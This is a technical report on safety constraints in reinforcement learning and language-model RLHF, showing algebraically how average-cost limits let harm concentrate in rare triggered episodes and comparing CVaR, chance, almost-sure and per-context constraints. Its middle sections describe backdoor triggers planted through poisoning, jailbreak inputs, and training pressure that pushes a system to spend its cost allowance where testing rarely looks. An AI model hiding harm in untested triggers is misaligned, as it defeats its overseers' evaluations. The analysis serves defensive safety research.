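# Average-Cost Safety Constraints and Harm Concentrated in Rare Triggered Episodes

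## Safety constraints, costs and triggers

A safety constraint in machine learning limits how much harm or rule-breaking a system may cause while it carries out its task. Engineers usually apply the limit to an average. They run the system many times, give each run a number for the harm it did, called its cost, and require the mean cost to stay at or below a chosen level.

Two systems with the same average cost can behave very differently. Suppose one delivery robot scrapes a wall lightly on every trip, at a cost of 1, while another knocks somebody down on one trip in every thousand, at a cost of 1,000, and makes the other 999 trips without incident. Both average 1 per trip, so a cap of 1 on average cost admits both. The problem is worse if the bad trips share a trigger. If the second robot knocks somebody down every time it meets a floor marking of a certain colour, people who work near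 that marking face a cost of 1,000 on every trip past it, whatever the average over the building. When does a cap on average cost allow harm of this kind, and do other constraints allow less of it?

### Episodes, policies and the price of cost

An episode is one complete run of a system, such as one delivery, or one prompt to a language model together with the model's response. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the system chooses its actions; it may choose at random among several. Each step of an episode brings a reward, a number for progress on the task, and a cost. Adding up the step costs gives the cumulative cost of the episode,

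C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H,

where H is the number of steps. Costs here are zero or more unless the text says otherwise. (Many papers also discount later steps, so that they count for less. Nothing below turns on this.)

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit on each. With a single cost, and R for the total reward of an episode, the problem is to

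maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The symbol E stands for an average over everything random in an episode, including where it starts, how the environment responds and what the policy chooses. The condition E[C] ≤ d is the expected-cost constraint, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the most common type in the field. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity partly to expected cost having the same mathematical structure as expected reward. A weighted sum of the two is therefore another expected reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods apply to it.

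The weight in that sum is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a given λ, the training algorithm improves the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, as if there were no constraint. It then takes the average cost per episode in the latest batch, Ĉ, and resets λ to λ + η(Ĉ − d), or to zero if that number is negative, where η is a small step size. λ therefore rises when the average cost is above the limit d, which pushes the next policy towards lower-cost behaviour, and falls when the average is below it. The two steps alternate until the average settles near d, or until λ reaches zero because the constraint no longer binds. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method of this kind, adjusts λ from the mean cost per episode relative to the limit, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes. Over a large enough batch, the two delivery robots would therefore produce the same adjustment.

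### The same constraint in a language model

A language model fits this scheme with little change. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces its end marker.

The best-known use of an expected-cost constraint on a language model is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Dai and colleagues wanted to separate helpfulness from harm because the two goals of being helpful and avoiding harm often conflict. A refusal, for example, is safe but unhelpful. Their crowdworkers labelled a question and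 answer as safe only if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The same workers then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues first required the cost to be at or below zero for every prompt and every response. They argued that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of all possible responses, so they replaced this requirement with a condition on the average cost over training prompts and sampled responses, E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d is a safety margin. (In the notation used here, the limit is −d.) A Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition as described above. They present the margin as a way to control the probability of harmful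 responses, but the formula constrains only the mean cost. Costs can also be negative, contrary to the convention that they are zero or more, so a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one.

The set-up has lasted. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as "the standard constrained RLHF objective".

### Four other constraints

In the formulas that follow, d limits an average and b limits the cost of a single episode.

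A **chance constraint** requires that at most a share ε of episodes cost more than b:

P(C > b) ≤ ε.

The chance constraint is the same as a constraint on value at risk (VaR), finance's name for a quantile of cost. The quantile here is the smallest cost that at least a share 1 − ε of episodes do not exceed, and it is at most b exactly when the chance constraint holds. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, find this measure most useful where there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. In that case the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint differ little, because if an episode costs 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability of failure. For language models, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint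 to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. For each example in a safety set, they measure how far fine-tuning has lowered the log-probability of the desired safe response. Their main experiments allow this drop to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

A **CVaR constraint** requires that the average cost of the worst share α of episodes stay at or below d:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }.

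CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is also called expected shortfall in finance. The formula reaches its minimum when ν is the quantile that cuts off the worst share α, so CVaR is that quantile plus the average excess beyond it. Chow and colleagues instead use α for the confidence level, so their 0.99 is 0.01 here, and Entesari and Fazlyab use α for the share this report writes as ε.

An **almost-sure constraint** requires that cost stay at or below b in every episode, except on a set of probability zero:

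P(C ≤ b) = 1.

Because costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall during an episode, so a limit on the final total also applies at every earlier step. Ji and colleagues build on this by tracking how much of the budget remains as a response unfolds. A related constraint limits the cost of each step instead of the total. It suits cases like a robot arm's torque limits, where Kushwaha and colleagues point out that exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware beyond repair.

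A **per-context constraint** sets a separate limit for each prompt or scenario x, with no averaging across them:

E[C | x] ≤ d for every x.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies a separate constraint on refusals to each prompt. The probability that the model refuses must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. The expected-cost constraint has a single multiplier, λ, but this method keeps one for each training example, so the multiplier can be large for a badly handled prompt and zero for the others. Each constraint still averages over the responses that the model might give to the same prompt, whereas an almost-sure constraint removes that average too.

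The table applies the five definitions to the two delivery robots, with d = 1, b = 10, and ε = α = 0.01.

| Constraint | Cost of 1 on every trip | Cost of 1,000 on one trip in a thousand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | average 1: meets it | average 1: meets it |
| Chance | no trips above 10: meets it | 0.1% of trips above 10: meets it |
| CVaR | worst 1% average 1: meets it | worst 1% average 100: fails |
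| Almost-sure | meets it | fails |
| Per-context | meets it | fails if the bad trips belong to one context; meets it if they are equally likely in all |

The verdicts depend on the settings. For example, a chance constraint with ε at 0.0005 would exclude the second robot. The verdict in the last row depends on what counts as a context. If nobody lists the floor marking as a separate context, the per-context constraint averages over episodes with and without it.

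### Triggers and three adversaries

A trigger is a condition on which a policy's misbehaviour depends, such as a phrase in a prompt, a date or the colour of a marking. Its probability p is the share of tested or training episodes that contain it, and the triggered cost, E[C | T], is the average cost of those episodes. If the second robot does harm whenever it meets the marking and never otherwise, p is 0.001 and the triggered cost is 1,000. The highest triggered cost that each constraint permits depends on both p and the limit.

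The word "trigger" comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a trojan in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a malicious change to a model that is hard to detect and alters the model's behaviour in response to a signal from the attacker. NIST adds that this signal, the trigger, must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would impair the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

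NIST distinguishes training-stage attacks from deployment-stage attacks, a distinction that matters here because p describes only the episodes in which cost was measured.

An attacker can create a trigger by tampering with training. In the usual method, backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, such as images with a small white square. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the square appears, and the attacker adds the square to inputs once the model is in use. Changing the training code or the model's parameters can have the same effect. Testers who don't know the pattern have no reason to include it, so p in their episodes may well be zero. In that case, the backdoor changes neither the mean nor the tail of the costs they measure.

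Other attackers act only after deployment, by searching for prompts or images on which the model fails. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, are one example. These attacks can work even if nobody planted a weakness in the model. The attacker controls how often the harmful input appears. A prompt that made up one test episode in a million can make up every episode the attacker runs, and the average cost over the test prompts then no longer describes the costs in use.

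The remaining adversary is the trained system, when violations increase its reward. A full answer to a dangerous question may earn more reward than a refusal, a conflict that Dai and colleagues set out to manage. For a given λ, optimisation favours any violation that adds more reward than λ times its cost. Training therefore uses the allowed cost in the episodes where violations add the most reward per unit of cost, and if those episodes are rare, the harm concentrates in them. Whatever distinguishes those episodes then works as a trigger, though nobody planted one. Calling the system an adversary does not imply intention, since the pressure comes from the training objective.

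The answer to the opening question differs across the three cases. The trained system's gains and costs arise in the same episodes on which the trainer enforces the limit, so changing the form of the constraint directly changes which policies benefit the system. When somebody picks the inputs, the answer depends largely on whether the limit applies to each context separately or only to their average. A planted trigger that never appears in testing may escape all five constraints.

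Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, argue that average constraints leave individual harms uncontrolled because safe responses offset unsafe ones. Others hold that an average is enough when cost measures harm correctly and the total is what matters. *LACONIC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to response length, a different kind of cost, and sets an average budget so that hard problems can use more of it. Chow and colleagues would constrain the tail of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, extend that approach to language models with a constraint on the whole distribution that developers can weight towards the highest costs. Others want the limit to hold in every episode; *Learning to Act Safely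 with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) requires that no run accumulate more than a fixed number of units of damage. Another view is that the choice of formula matters less than the choice of situations to test, since a condition that never arises in testing adds nothing to any measured cost.

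## How much harm each constraint allows in a triggered episode

The highest triggered cost that a constraint permits follows algebraically from its definition. Here, costs are zero or more, and the trigger T is present in a share p of the episodes over which the constraint holds. The results concern true averages and probabilities, which a trainer can only estimate.

### Expected cost

Split the average cost by whether the trigger is present:

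E[C] = p E[C | T] + (1 − p) E[C | not T].

The last term cannot be negative, so p E[C | T] is at most E[C]. A limit of d on the average then gives

E[C | T] ≤ d/p.

A policy reaches this bound if, like the second delivery robot, it does no harm without the trigger. Halving the frequency of the trigger doubles the harm that the same limit permits in a triggered episode.

Routine costs use up part of the allowance. If ordinary episodes cost 5 each under a limit of 10, the triggered cost at p = 1/1000 can reach about 5,000, compared with 10,000 if ordinary episodes cost nothing. The argument depends on costs never being negative, which Wachi and colleagues also call important for their theorems.

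### Chance constraints

A chance constraint lets at most a share ε of episodes cost more than b. Triggered episodes that exceed b are some of these, so

P(C > b | T) ≤ ε/p.

If p is at or below ε, the right-hand side is at least 1, so every triggered episode may exceed the limit. If p is greater than ε, at most a fraction ε/p of them may. In both cases, the constraint does not limit the size of the excess. It treats a robot that does harm of 1,000 on one trip in a thousand the same as one that does harm of 1,000,000 equally often.

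Rigter (2022) makes the same criticism of value at risk (VaR) in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, since VaR does not depend on how costs are distributed beyond the quantile. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, a paper on financial risk, says that an advantage of CVaR is that it can measure dangers beyond VaR.

If no episode can cost more than some maximum M, a chance constraint bounds the triggered cost. In the worst case, as many triggered episodes as possible cost M and the others cost b, so the bound is b + (M − b) × min(1, ε/p).

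### CVaR constraints

The bound for CVaR is easiest to prove from a second definition, known as the dual form. Imagine an adversary who assigns a weight w to every episode and wants the weighted average cost to be as high as possible. The weights must average 1, and none may exceed 1/α. CVaR is the highest average that this adversary can reach:

CVaR_α(C) = max { E[wC] : 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α, E[w] = 1 }.

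*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) describes CVaR as an "adversarially reweighted expectation". When α is 0.01, the adversary can give an episode at most 100 times its normal weight. The expected harm is highest when the worst 1% of episodes get a weight of 100 and the others get zero, which yields the average harm of the worst 1%.

To see that no permitted weighting can exceed the CVaR defined earlier, take any number ν and any permitted weights:

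E[wC] = ν + E[w(C − ν)] ≤ ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α.

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because max(C − ν, 0) is at least C − ν and at least zero, and w never exceeds 1/α. CVaR was defined earlier as the minimum of the right-hand side over ν, so every permitted weighting gives an average at or below CVaR, and therefore at or below L if L is the limit on CVaR.

If p is at least α, we can give each triggered episode the weight 1/p and every other episode zero. These weights average 1 and stay within the ceiling, since 1/p is no more than 1/α. The weighted average is then the mean cost of a triggered episode, so E[C | T] ≤ L.

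If p is smaller than α, the weight 1/p breaks the ceiling. Give the triggered episodes the highest weight allowed, 1/α, and spread the remaining weight evenly over the others. The triggered episodes then contribute (p/α) E[C | T] to the weighted average, and the others contribute zero or more. It follows that (p/α) E[C | T] ≤ L, or E[C | T] ≤ αL/p. A policy that costs αL/p in every triggered episode and nothing elsewhere meets the constraint exactly, so no tighter bound exists. The two cases combine into

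E[C | T] ≤ L × max(1, α/p).

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same relationship to audit finished models. They show that the worst average loss over all subpopulations of share α or more equals a CVaR, so an auditor can cover all these groups without listing them. In a dataset on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they set α at 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over had that share. An auditor with no natural choice of α can fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which the worst average stays below it. No trigger more frequent than this α can then push the average cost of the episodes it affects over the limit. The guarantee covers only the attributes the auditor included, so an audit by age and race would not detect a trigger hidden in the wording of a prompt.

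The CVaR bound also applies to the average over triggered episodes, which can hide variation among them. Any subset of these episodes can be treated as having its own, rarer trigger. With L = 10 and α = 1%, a trigger present in 5% of episodes has an average cost of at most 10, but one in fifty of those episodes, or 0.1% of the total, can average 100 if all other episodes cost nothing.

Comparing a CVaR limit with an expected-cost limit of the same size favours CVaR, because the CVaR limit is stricter. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) notes that, for non-negative costs, CVaR is at least the mean and at most the mean divided by α. An expected-cost limit of αL, which is 0.1 here, would therefore also keep CVaR within 10 and give the same bound on rare triggers. However, a CVaR limit can restrict rare harm without restricting routine costs as tightly. For example, the CVaR limit of 10 allows a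 policy that costs 1 in every episode, while the expected-cost limit of 0.1 rules it out.

### CVaR as robustness to a changed environment

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that an adversary who reweights whole episodes is equivalent to one who alters the environment itself.

In this set-up, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by some factor at every step, while keeping the probabilities valid. The product of the factors along any episode must not exceed a budget η. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is then exactly CVaR with α = 1/η.

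The proof uses the fact that an episode's probability is the product of its step probabilities. If the adversary multiplies each step's probability by some factor, the episode's probability is multiplied by the product of those factors. This product averages 1 over all episodes and never exceeds η, so it meets the same conditions as the weight w. For α = 1%, the budget η is 100. The adversary could make one transition 100 times as likely, or two transitions in the same episode 10 times as likely each, but it could not make the worst outcome 100 times as likely at every step. Chow and colleagues contrast this with older robust models that allow the worst case at every step and so lead to much more cautious policies.

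The paper also tests the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. One policy minimised average cost and another minimised CVaR with α at 0.11, both on an accurate map. The test maps then gave each obstacle an even chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. Over 400 runs, the average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. The CVaR policy took slightly longer routes, with an average cost on successful runs of 18.9 against 18.1. These routes helped even though the theorem does not cover every change in the test. A moved obstacle can cause a collision that had probability zero on the original map, while the theorem only allows probabilities to be multiplied, which leaves a zero at zero.

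The paper's algorithm for finding the policy with the lowest CVaR can miss that policy, however finely it divides the range of α. Hau, Delage and colleagues later gave an example of this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They also proved that the underlying calculation of CVaR is correct for a fixed policy. The bounds on triggered cost concern a fixed policy and do not depend on the algorithm.

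### Almost-sure and per-context constraints

An almost-sure constraint requires P(C > b) to be zero. The probability that a triggered episode costs more than b is at most P(C > b)/p, so it is also zero for any trigger with p above zero, however rare. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this formulation as "much stronger" than average and CVaR constraints.

CVaR ranges from the mean cost to the maximum cost, depending on α. At α = 1, it is the mean, and the bound becomes L/p. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the maximum, and the bound for any given trigger settles at L.

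At p = 0, none of these constraints limits the triggered cost. An almost-sure constraint allows exceptions on a set of probability zero, and the trigger can be such a set. The CVaR adversary reweights events by multiplying their probabilities, so it affects only events with nonzero probability (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*).

A per-context constraint bounds the triggered cost at d if the trigger consists of one or more of the listed contexts. If the trigger covers only part of a context, the constraint limits only the average cost across that context, so the triggered cost can exceed d. For example, suppose a developer treats all trips on one floor of a building as a single context with a limit of 10, and 2% of them pass the dangerous marking. That 2% can have an average cost of 500 if the other trips cost nothing.

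### The bounds in numbers

In the table, every limit is 10, and α and ε are both 1%. The right-hand columns are for the case where no episode can have a cost above 1,000.

| Constraint | p = 1/1000 | p = 5% | p = 1/1000, cost capped | p = 5%, cost capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance | no bound | no bound on size; at most 20% of triggered episodes above 10 | 1,000 | 208 |
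| CVaR | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Almost-sure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Per-context, trigger listed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the cap in place and p at 1/1000, the expected-cost constraint does not limit triggered harm. A policy could do the maximum damage of 1,000 in every triggered episode and add only 1 to the average, which is allowed to reach 10. The constraint has no effect for any trigger with a frequency of 1% or less, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. The chance constraint also has no effect at these frequencies, because ε is 1%. The CVaR constraint stops having an effect only when the trigger is as rare as one episode in 10,000.

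For the more common trigger, the cap makes the chance constraint almost equivalent to the expected-cost constraint. A fifth of the triggered episodes can cost 1,000 each and the rest 10 each, for an average of 208.

### Costs of 0 or 1

CVaR differs from the mean because costs differ in size. If an episode costs 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, that difference disappears. Let m be the mean cost, which is also the share of episodes with a violation. When m is at least α, the worst share α consists entirely of violations and CVaR is 1. When m is smaller, the worst share contains all the violations along with some harmless episodes, and its average is m/α. In short,

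CVaR_α(C) = min(1, m/α).

Knowing m is enough to calculate CVaR, so a CVaR limit L below 1 is equivalent to a limit of αL on the mean. With α = 1% and L = 0.5, violations may occur in up to 0.5% of episodes. A trigger present in 0.1% of episodes could therefore cause a violation every time and still meet the limit.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula for classification errors. It concludes that, among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) extends this result to many other criteria.

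Randomised models are an exception. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong about the same example. A system that picks one at random has an error probability of at most 0.2 on any example, so its CVaR at α = 10% is 0.2. A single classifier with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. The improvement depends on averaging over the random choice before selecting the worst examples. A language model's responses are random too, so a developer who estimates the probability of a harmful response to each prompt, and then takes the CVaR across prompts, gets information that the overall rate of harm does not provide.

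The size of the harm also matters when an episode can contain several violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost constraint that, without discounting, limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ. This guarantees that at most a share δ of episodes contain any unsafe step, but limiting that share to δ does not limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. If 1% of episodes contain 50 unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the policy meets a 1% chance constraint, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. CVaR would distinguish these episodes from ones with a single unsafe step.

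### Permitting concentration and rewarding it

The bounds describe the worst policy that each constraint permits. A policy trained for reward may stay far below them, depending on where violations bring the most reward and how heavily the constraint penalizes them.

Economists have studied expected-cost constraints in another setting, where a budget limits expected spending on treatment. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) shows that the optimal rule is to rank people by expected gain divided by expected cost, and treat them in that order until the money runs out or treatment stops helping. In one of the paper's examples, intensive care raises one type of patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and takes 20 days. It raises another type's chance by 5 points and takes 5 days, so admitting the second type saves twice as many lives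 per bed.

The same reasoning applies with situations in place of patients, violations in place of treatments, and the Lagrange multiplier λ as the cut-off. The frequency of a situation multiplies both the reward and the cost of violations there, so it cancels out of the ratio of reward to cost. A situation's rarity therefore makes violations there neither more nor less likely.

The ranking uses expected gains and costs given what the policy can observe, so a robot that cannot see the floor marking cannot single out the trips that pass it. Kalashnov and colleagues advise considering other objectives when a policymaker wants to avoid harm to particular subgroups.

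An example shows how the constraints differ. Suppose a delivery robot can gain reward by driving less carefully. In a busy corridor, which it crosses on half its trips, each unit of cost brings 1 unit of reward, up to a cost of 20. Past the marked floor, on one trip in 1,000, each unit of cost brings 2 units of reward, up to a cost of 10,000. No trip includes both places, and careless driving gains nothing elsewhere. With the limits at 10 and α and ε at 1%, as before, the policies with the highest reward have these costs:

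| Constraint | Cost of a corridor trip | Cost of a trip past the marking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 0 | 10,000 |
| Chance | 10 on most trips, 20 on a few | 10,000 |
| CVaR | 10 | 10 |
| Almost-sure | 10 | 10 |

Under the expected-cost constraint, the robot uses its whole allowance at the marking because each unit of cost brings more reward there. It gains an average of 20 units of reward per trip, compared with 10 if it used the allowance in the corridor. If each unit of cost at the marking brought only half a unit of reward, the best policy would have a cost of 20 in the corridor and none at the marking, although the constraint would still permit a triggered cost of 10,000.

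The chance constraint caps the share of trips that exceed the cost limit at 1%, but not how far they exceed it. A trip with a cost of 11 uses as much of that quota as one with a cost of 10,000. Once a trip is over the limit, any further gain is worth taking, however small the gain or great the harm. The marking accounts for 0.1% of trips, and the robot fills the rest of the quota with corridor trips, each with a cost of 20.

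In the penalised reward, CVaR puts no penalty on cost up to the quantile ν and a penalty of λ/α on each unit above it. The worst 1% of trips consists of the 0.1% that pass the marking and 0.9% that use the corridor, so raising the cost at the marking by 9 would require the robot to lower its corridor cost by 1. Averaged over all trips, this would gain 0.018 units of reward at the marking and lose 0.5 in the corridor. Concentrating cost at the marking increases the average reward only if each unit of cost there brings more than about 56 times as much reward as a unit in the corridor. Under the expected-cost constraint, it only had to bring more reward than a unit in the corridor. If the ratio exceeds 56, the best policy has a cost of 100 at the marking, the most that the CVaR constraint allows, and none in the corridor.

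CVaR doesn't count cost below the quantile. Rigter proves that a policy with the lowest possible CVaR can therefore switch, partway through an episode, to any behaviour certain to keep the total cost at or below the quantile, without changing its CVaR. Rigter uses this freedom to reduce average cost, but a policy trained for reward can use it to do more routine harm, as the robot does in the corridor.

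### An attacker who makes the trigger more common

An attacker who discovers the trigger after deployment can raise its frequency from p to q. The policy stays the same, and so does the triggered cost, but the average cost in use becomes

q E[C | T] + (1 − q) E[C | not T].

This change is another reweighting. Triggered episodes receive the weight q/p, and the others receive a weight below 1. If q/p is at most 1/α, the CVaR adversary could have chosen these weights, so a CVaR limit of L still bounds the average cost in use. If q/p is larger, scaling the weights down to the ceiling shows that the average can rise above L only in proportion:

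average cost in use ≤ L × max(1, αq/p).

Setting α to 1 gives the result for an expected-cost limit, dq/p.

These figures assume p = 1/1000, the limits in the table and no cap on cost. If the attacker raises the trigger's frequency a hundredfold to 10%, the largest increase that α = 1% covers, the average cost in use can reach 1,000 under the expected-cost constraint but stays at or below 10 under the CVaR constraint. If every episode contains the trigger, the average can reach 10,000 under the expected-cost constraint and 100 under the CVaR constraint. An almost-sure constraint keeps the average at or below 10 in both cases. A per-context constraint does too, if every episode belongs to a listed context and the trigger is one of them. Under the chance constraint, about 11% of episodes in use can exceed the limit by any amount when q is 10%.

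An attacker can also choose among triggers, and the rarest ones allow the most harm. If a trigger occurs in one episode in a million, the expected-cost constraint permits a triggered cost of 10 million, the CVaR constraint permits 100,000, and the almost-sure constraint still permits only 10. If the triggering input had no chance of occurring where the constraint applied, even the almost-sure constraint sets no limit, because q/p is infinite for any q above zero.

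## The case that average-cost constraints leave rare harm uncontrolled

An average constraint limits the total harm that a system does over many episodes. It limits the harm to people who meet a trigger only through that harm's contribution to the total. Critics of average constraints argue that better engineering cannot fix this, because the flaw is in the requirement itself. Even if a developer had a perfect measure of harm, unlimited test data and a training method that always found the best permitted policy, the robot that knocks somebody down at every marked floor would still pass. Marked floors are rare enough to keep its average harm within the limit.

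Harm can disappear into an average through dilution or through compensation. In dilution, the harmful episodes are so rare that even a very large cost adds little to the mean. In compensation, safe episodes have negative costs, which cancel the positive costs of unsafe ones. To see how much each contributes, let the episodes without the trigger have an average cost of −a, where a is zero or more. A limit of d on the overall average then gives

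E[C | T] ≤ d/p + a(1 − p)/p.

The term d/p is the bound when costs are never negative, and it measures dilution. The other term is the extra harm that compensation permits. If the limit is zero and 99% of prompts have a cost of −10, the remaining 1% can have an average cost of 990, all of it through compensation. If the remaining share p is 1/1000 instead, that average can reach 9,990. Without negative costs, a limit of zero would permit no harm on any prompt with a nonzero probability.

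### Safe responses that pay for unsafe ones

When language models are trained with Safe RLHF, harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average cost, because the cost model scores harmless answers below zero. Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" and illustrate it with two prompts. The response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

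They define a model as expected safe if its average cost over the data is at or below zero, and as critically safe if every response it gives to the data's prompts has a cost at or below zero. Critical safety is an almost-sure constraint with b = 0. Every critically safe model is also expected safe, but the two-prompt model is expected safe without being critically safe.

If safe responses score −10 and unsafe ones score 5, up to two-thirds of all responses can be unsafe without the average rising above zero. The scores of safe responses can therefore offset common, moderate harm as well as rare, extreme harm.

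A negative score does not necessarily represent a benefit that could offset the harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on rankings. When annotators rank two harmless answers, the training objective pushes their scores apart. A score of −10 instead of −5 may mean only that an answer looked more harmless than the one it was compared with. The lower score does not reduce the harm to someone who receives a harmful answer to another prompt.

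The training method nevertheless treats these points as equal. Under the penalised reward r − λC, lowering a harmless answer's score from −10 to −11 raises the reward by the same amount as lowering a harmful answer's score from 5 to 4. If adding another warning to a harmless answer is easier than repairing a harmful one, optimisation favours the warning. Peng and colleagues describe the resulting model as too restrictive on some prompts and still unsafe on others.

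They looked for this effect in Alpaca-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They selected sets of training prompts on which its average cost started above zero, near zero or below zero. On the set that started below zero, the model already met the average constraint, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that constraint did not make the model safer in their main experiment. They also repeated the training five times with different random seeds and counted the unsafe responses in each batch of 128. At the end, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with only a few responses under their own method.

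The failure occurs because λ falls once the average is below the limit, so the updates increasingly favour helpfulness. The constraint then does little to reduce the remaining unsafe responses, however many there are. Peng and colleagues chose the prompts to produce this state, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training reaches it, but the experiment does show that a model in this state can stay there.

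### Counting only the positive part of cost

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0). A cost of −10 then counts as 0, while a cost of 5 still counts as 5, so the two-prompt model has an average of 2.5 instead of −2.5. Since C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response is safe, apart from responses of probability zero. An almost-sure constraint can therefore take the form of a condition on an average, which reinforcement learning methods can handle:

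maximise E[R] subject to E[C⁺] = 0.

(Training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to one in which the trainer picks a policy to maximise E[R] − λE[C⁺], while an opponent picks λ to minimise it. If the policy has any violations, the opponent can raise λ to make the penalty arbitrarily large, but otherwise λ has no effect. The trainer's best choice is therefore the most helpful policy without violations.

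In practice, the algorithm splits each batch into safe responses and unsafe ones, whose cost is above zero. It updates the model on safe responses for helpfulness alone, so it doesn't reward making them more harmless. On unsafe responses, it balances helpfulness against cost, with λ as the weight on cost. λ rises by an amount proportional to the batch average of C⁺ and, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, never falls. The algorithm caps λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

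The table gives the results for both models. SACPO, another method with an average constraint, trains on helpfulness preferences and safety preferences in separate stages. The cost model evaluated responses to prompts from the same collection as the training data, while GPT-4 evaluated responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
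| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| with SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

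The Alpaca-7B rows for Safe RLHF and RePO are the most informative. Their average costs are close and far below zero, yet 9.4% of responses were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with 3.9% under RePO. RePO also raised the helpfulness score while Safe RLHF lowered it, as one would expect if some of Safe RLHF's optimization goes toward making harmless answers more harmless.

The Llama-3.2-3B rows are weaker evidence about compensation. RePO lowered the average cost much further than Safe RLHF did there, so it could have produced fewer unsafe responses even if compensation played no part. Peng and colleagues also trained the RePO model with a learning rate two and a half times as high. SACPO did not meet the average constraint, with a mean cost of 4.12, so its unsafe responses are not evidence that a model can meet such a constraint and still be unsafe.

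RePO removes compensation but only partly removes dilution. Its equivalence proof lets λ grow without limit, but the algorithm caps λ, so a violation still improves the training objective if it adds more reward than λ times its cost. The penalty also still applies to an average. If training leaves E[C⁺] at 0.1 instead of zero, episodes containing a trigger that appears once in a thousand episodes can have an average cost of 100. With batches of 128 episodes, such a trigger would appear in only about one batch in eight, so most updates would contain no example of it.

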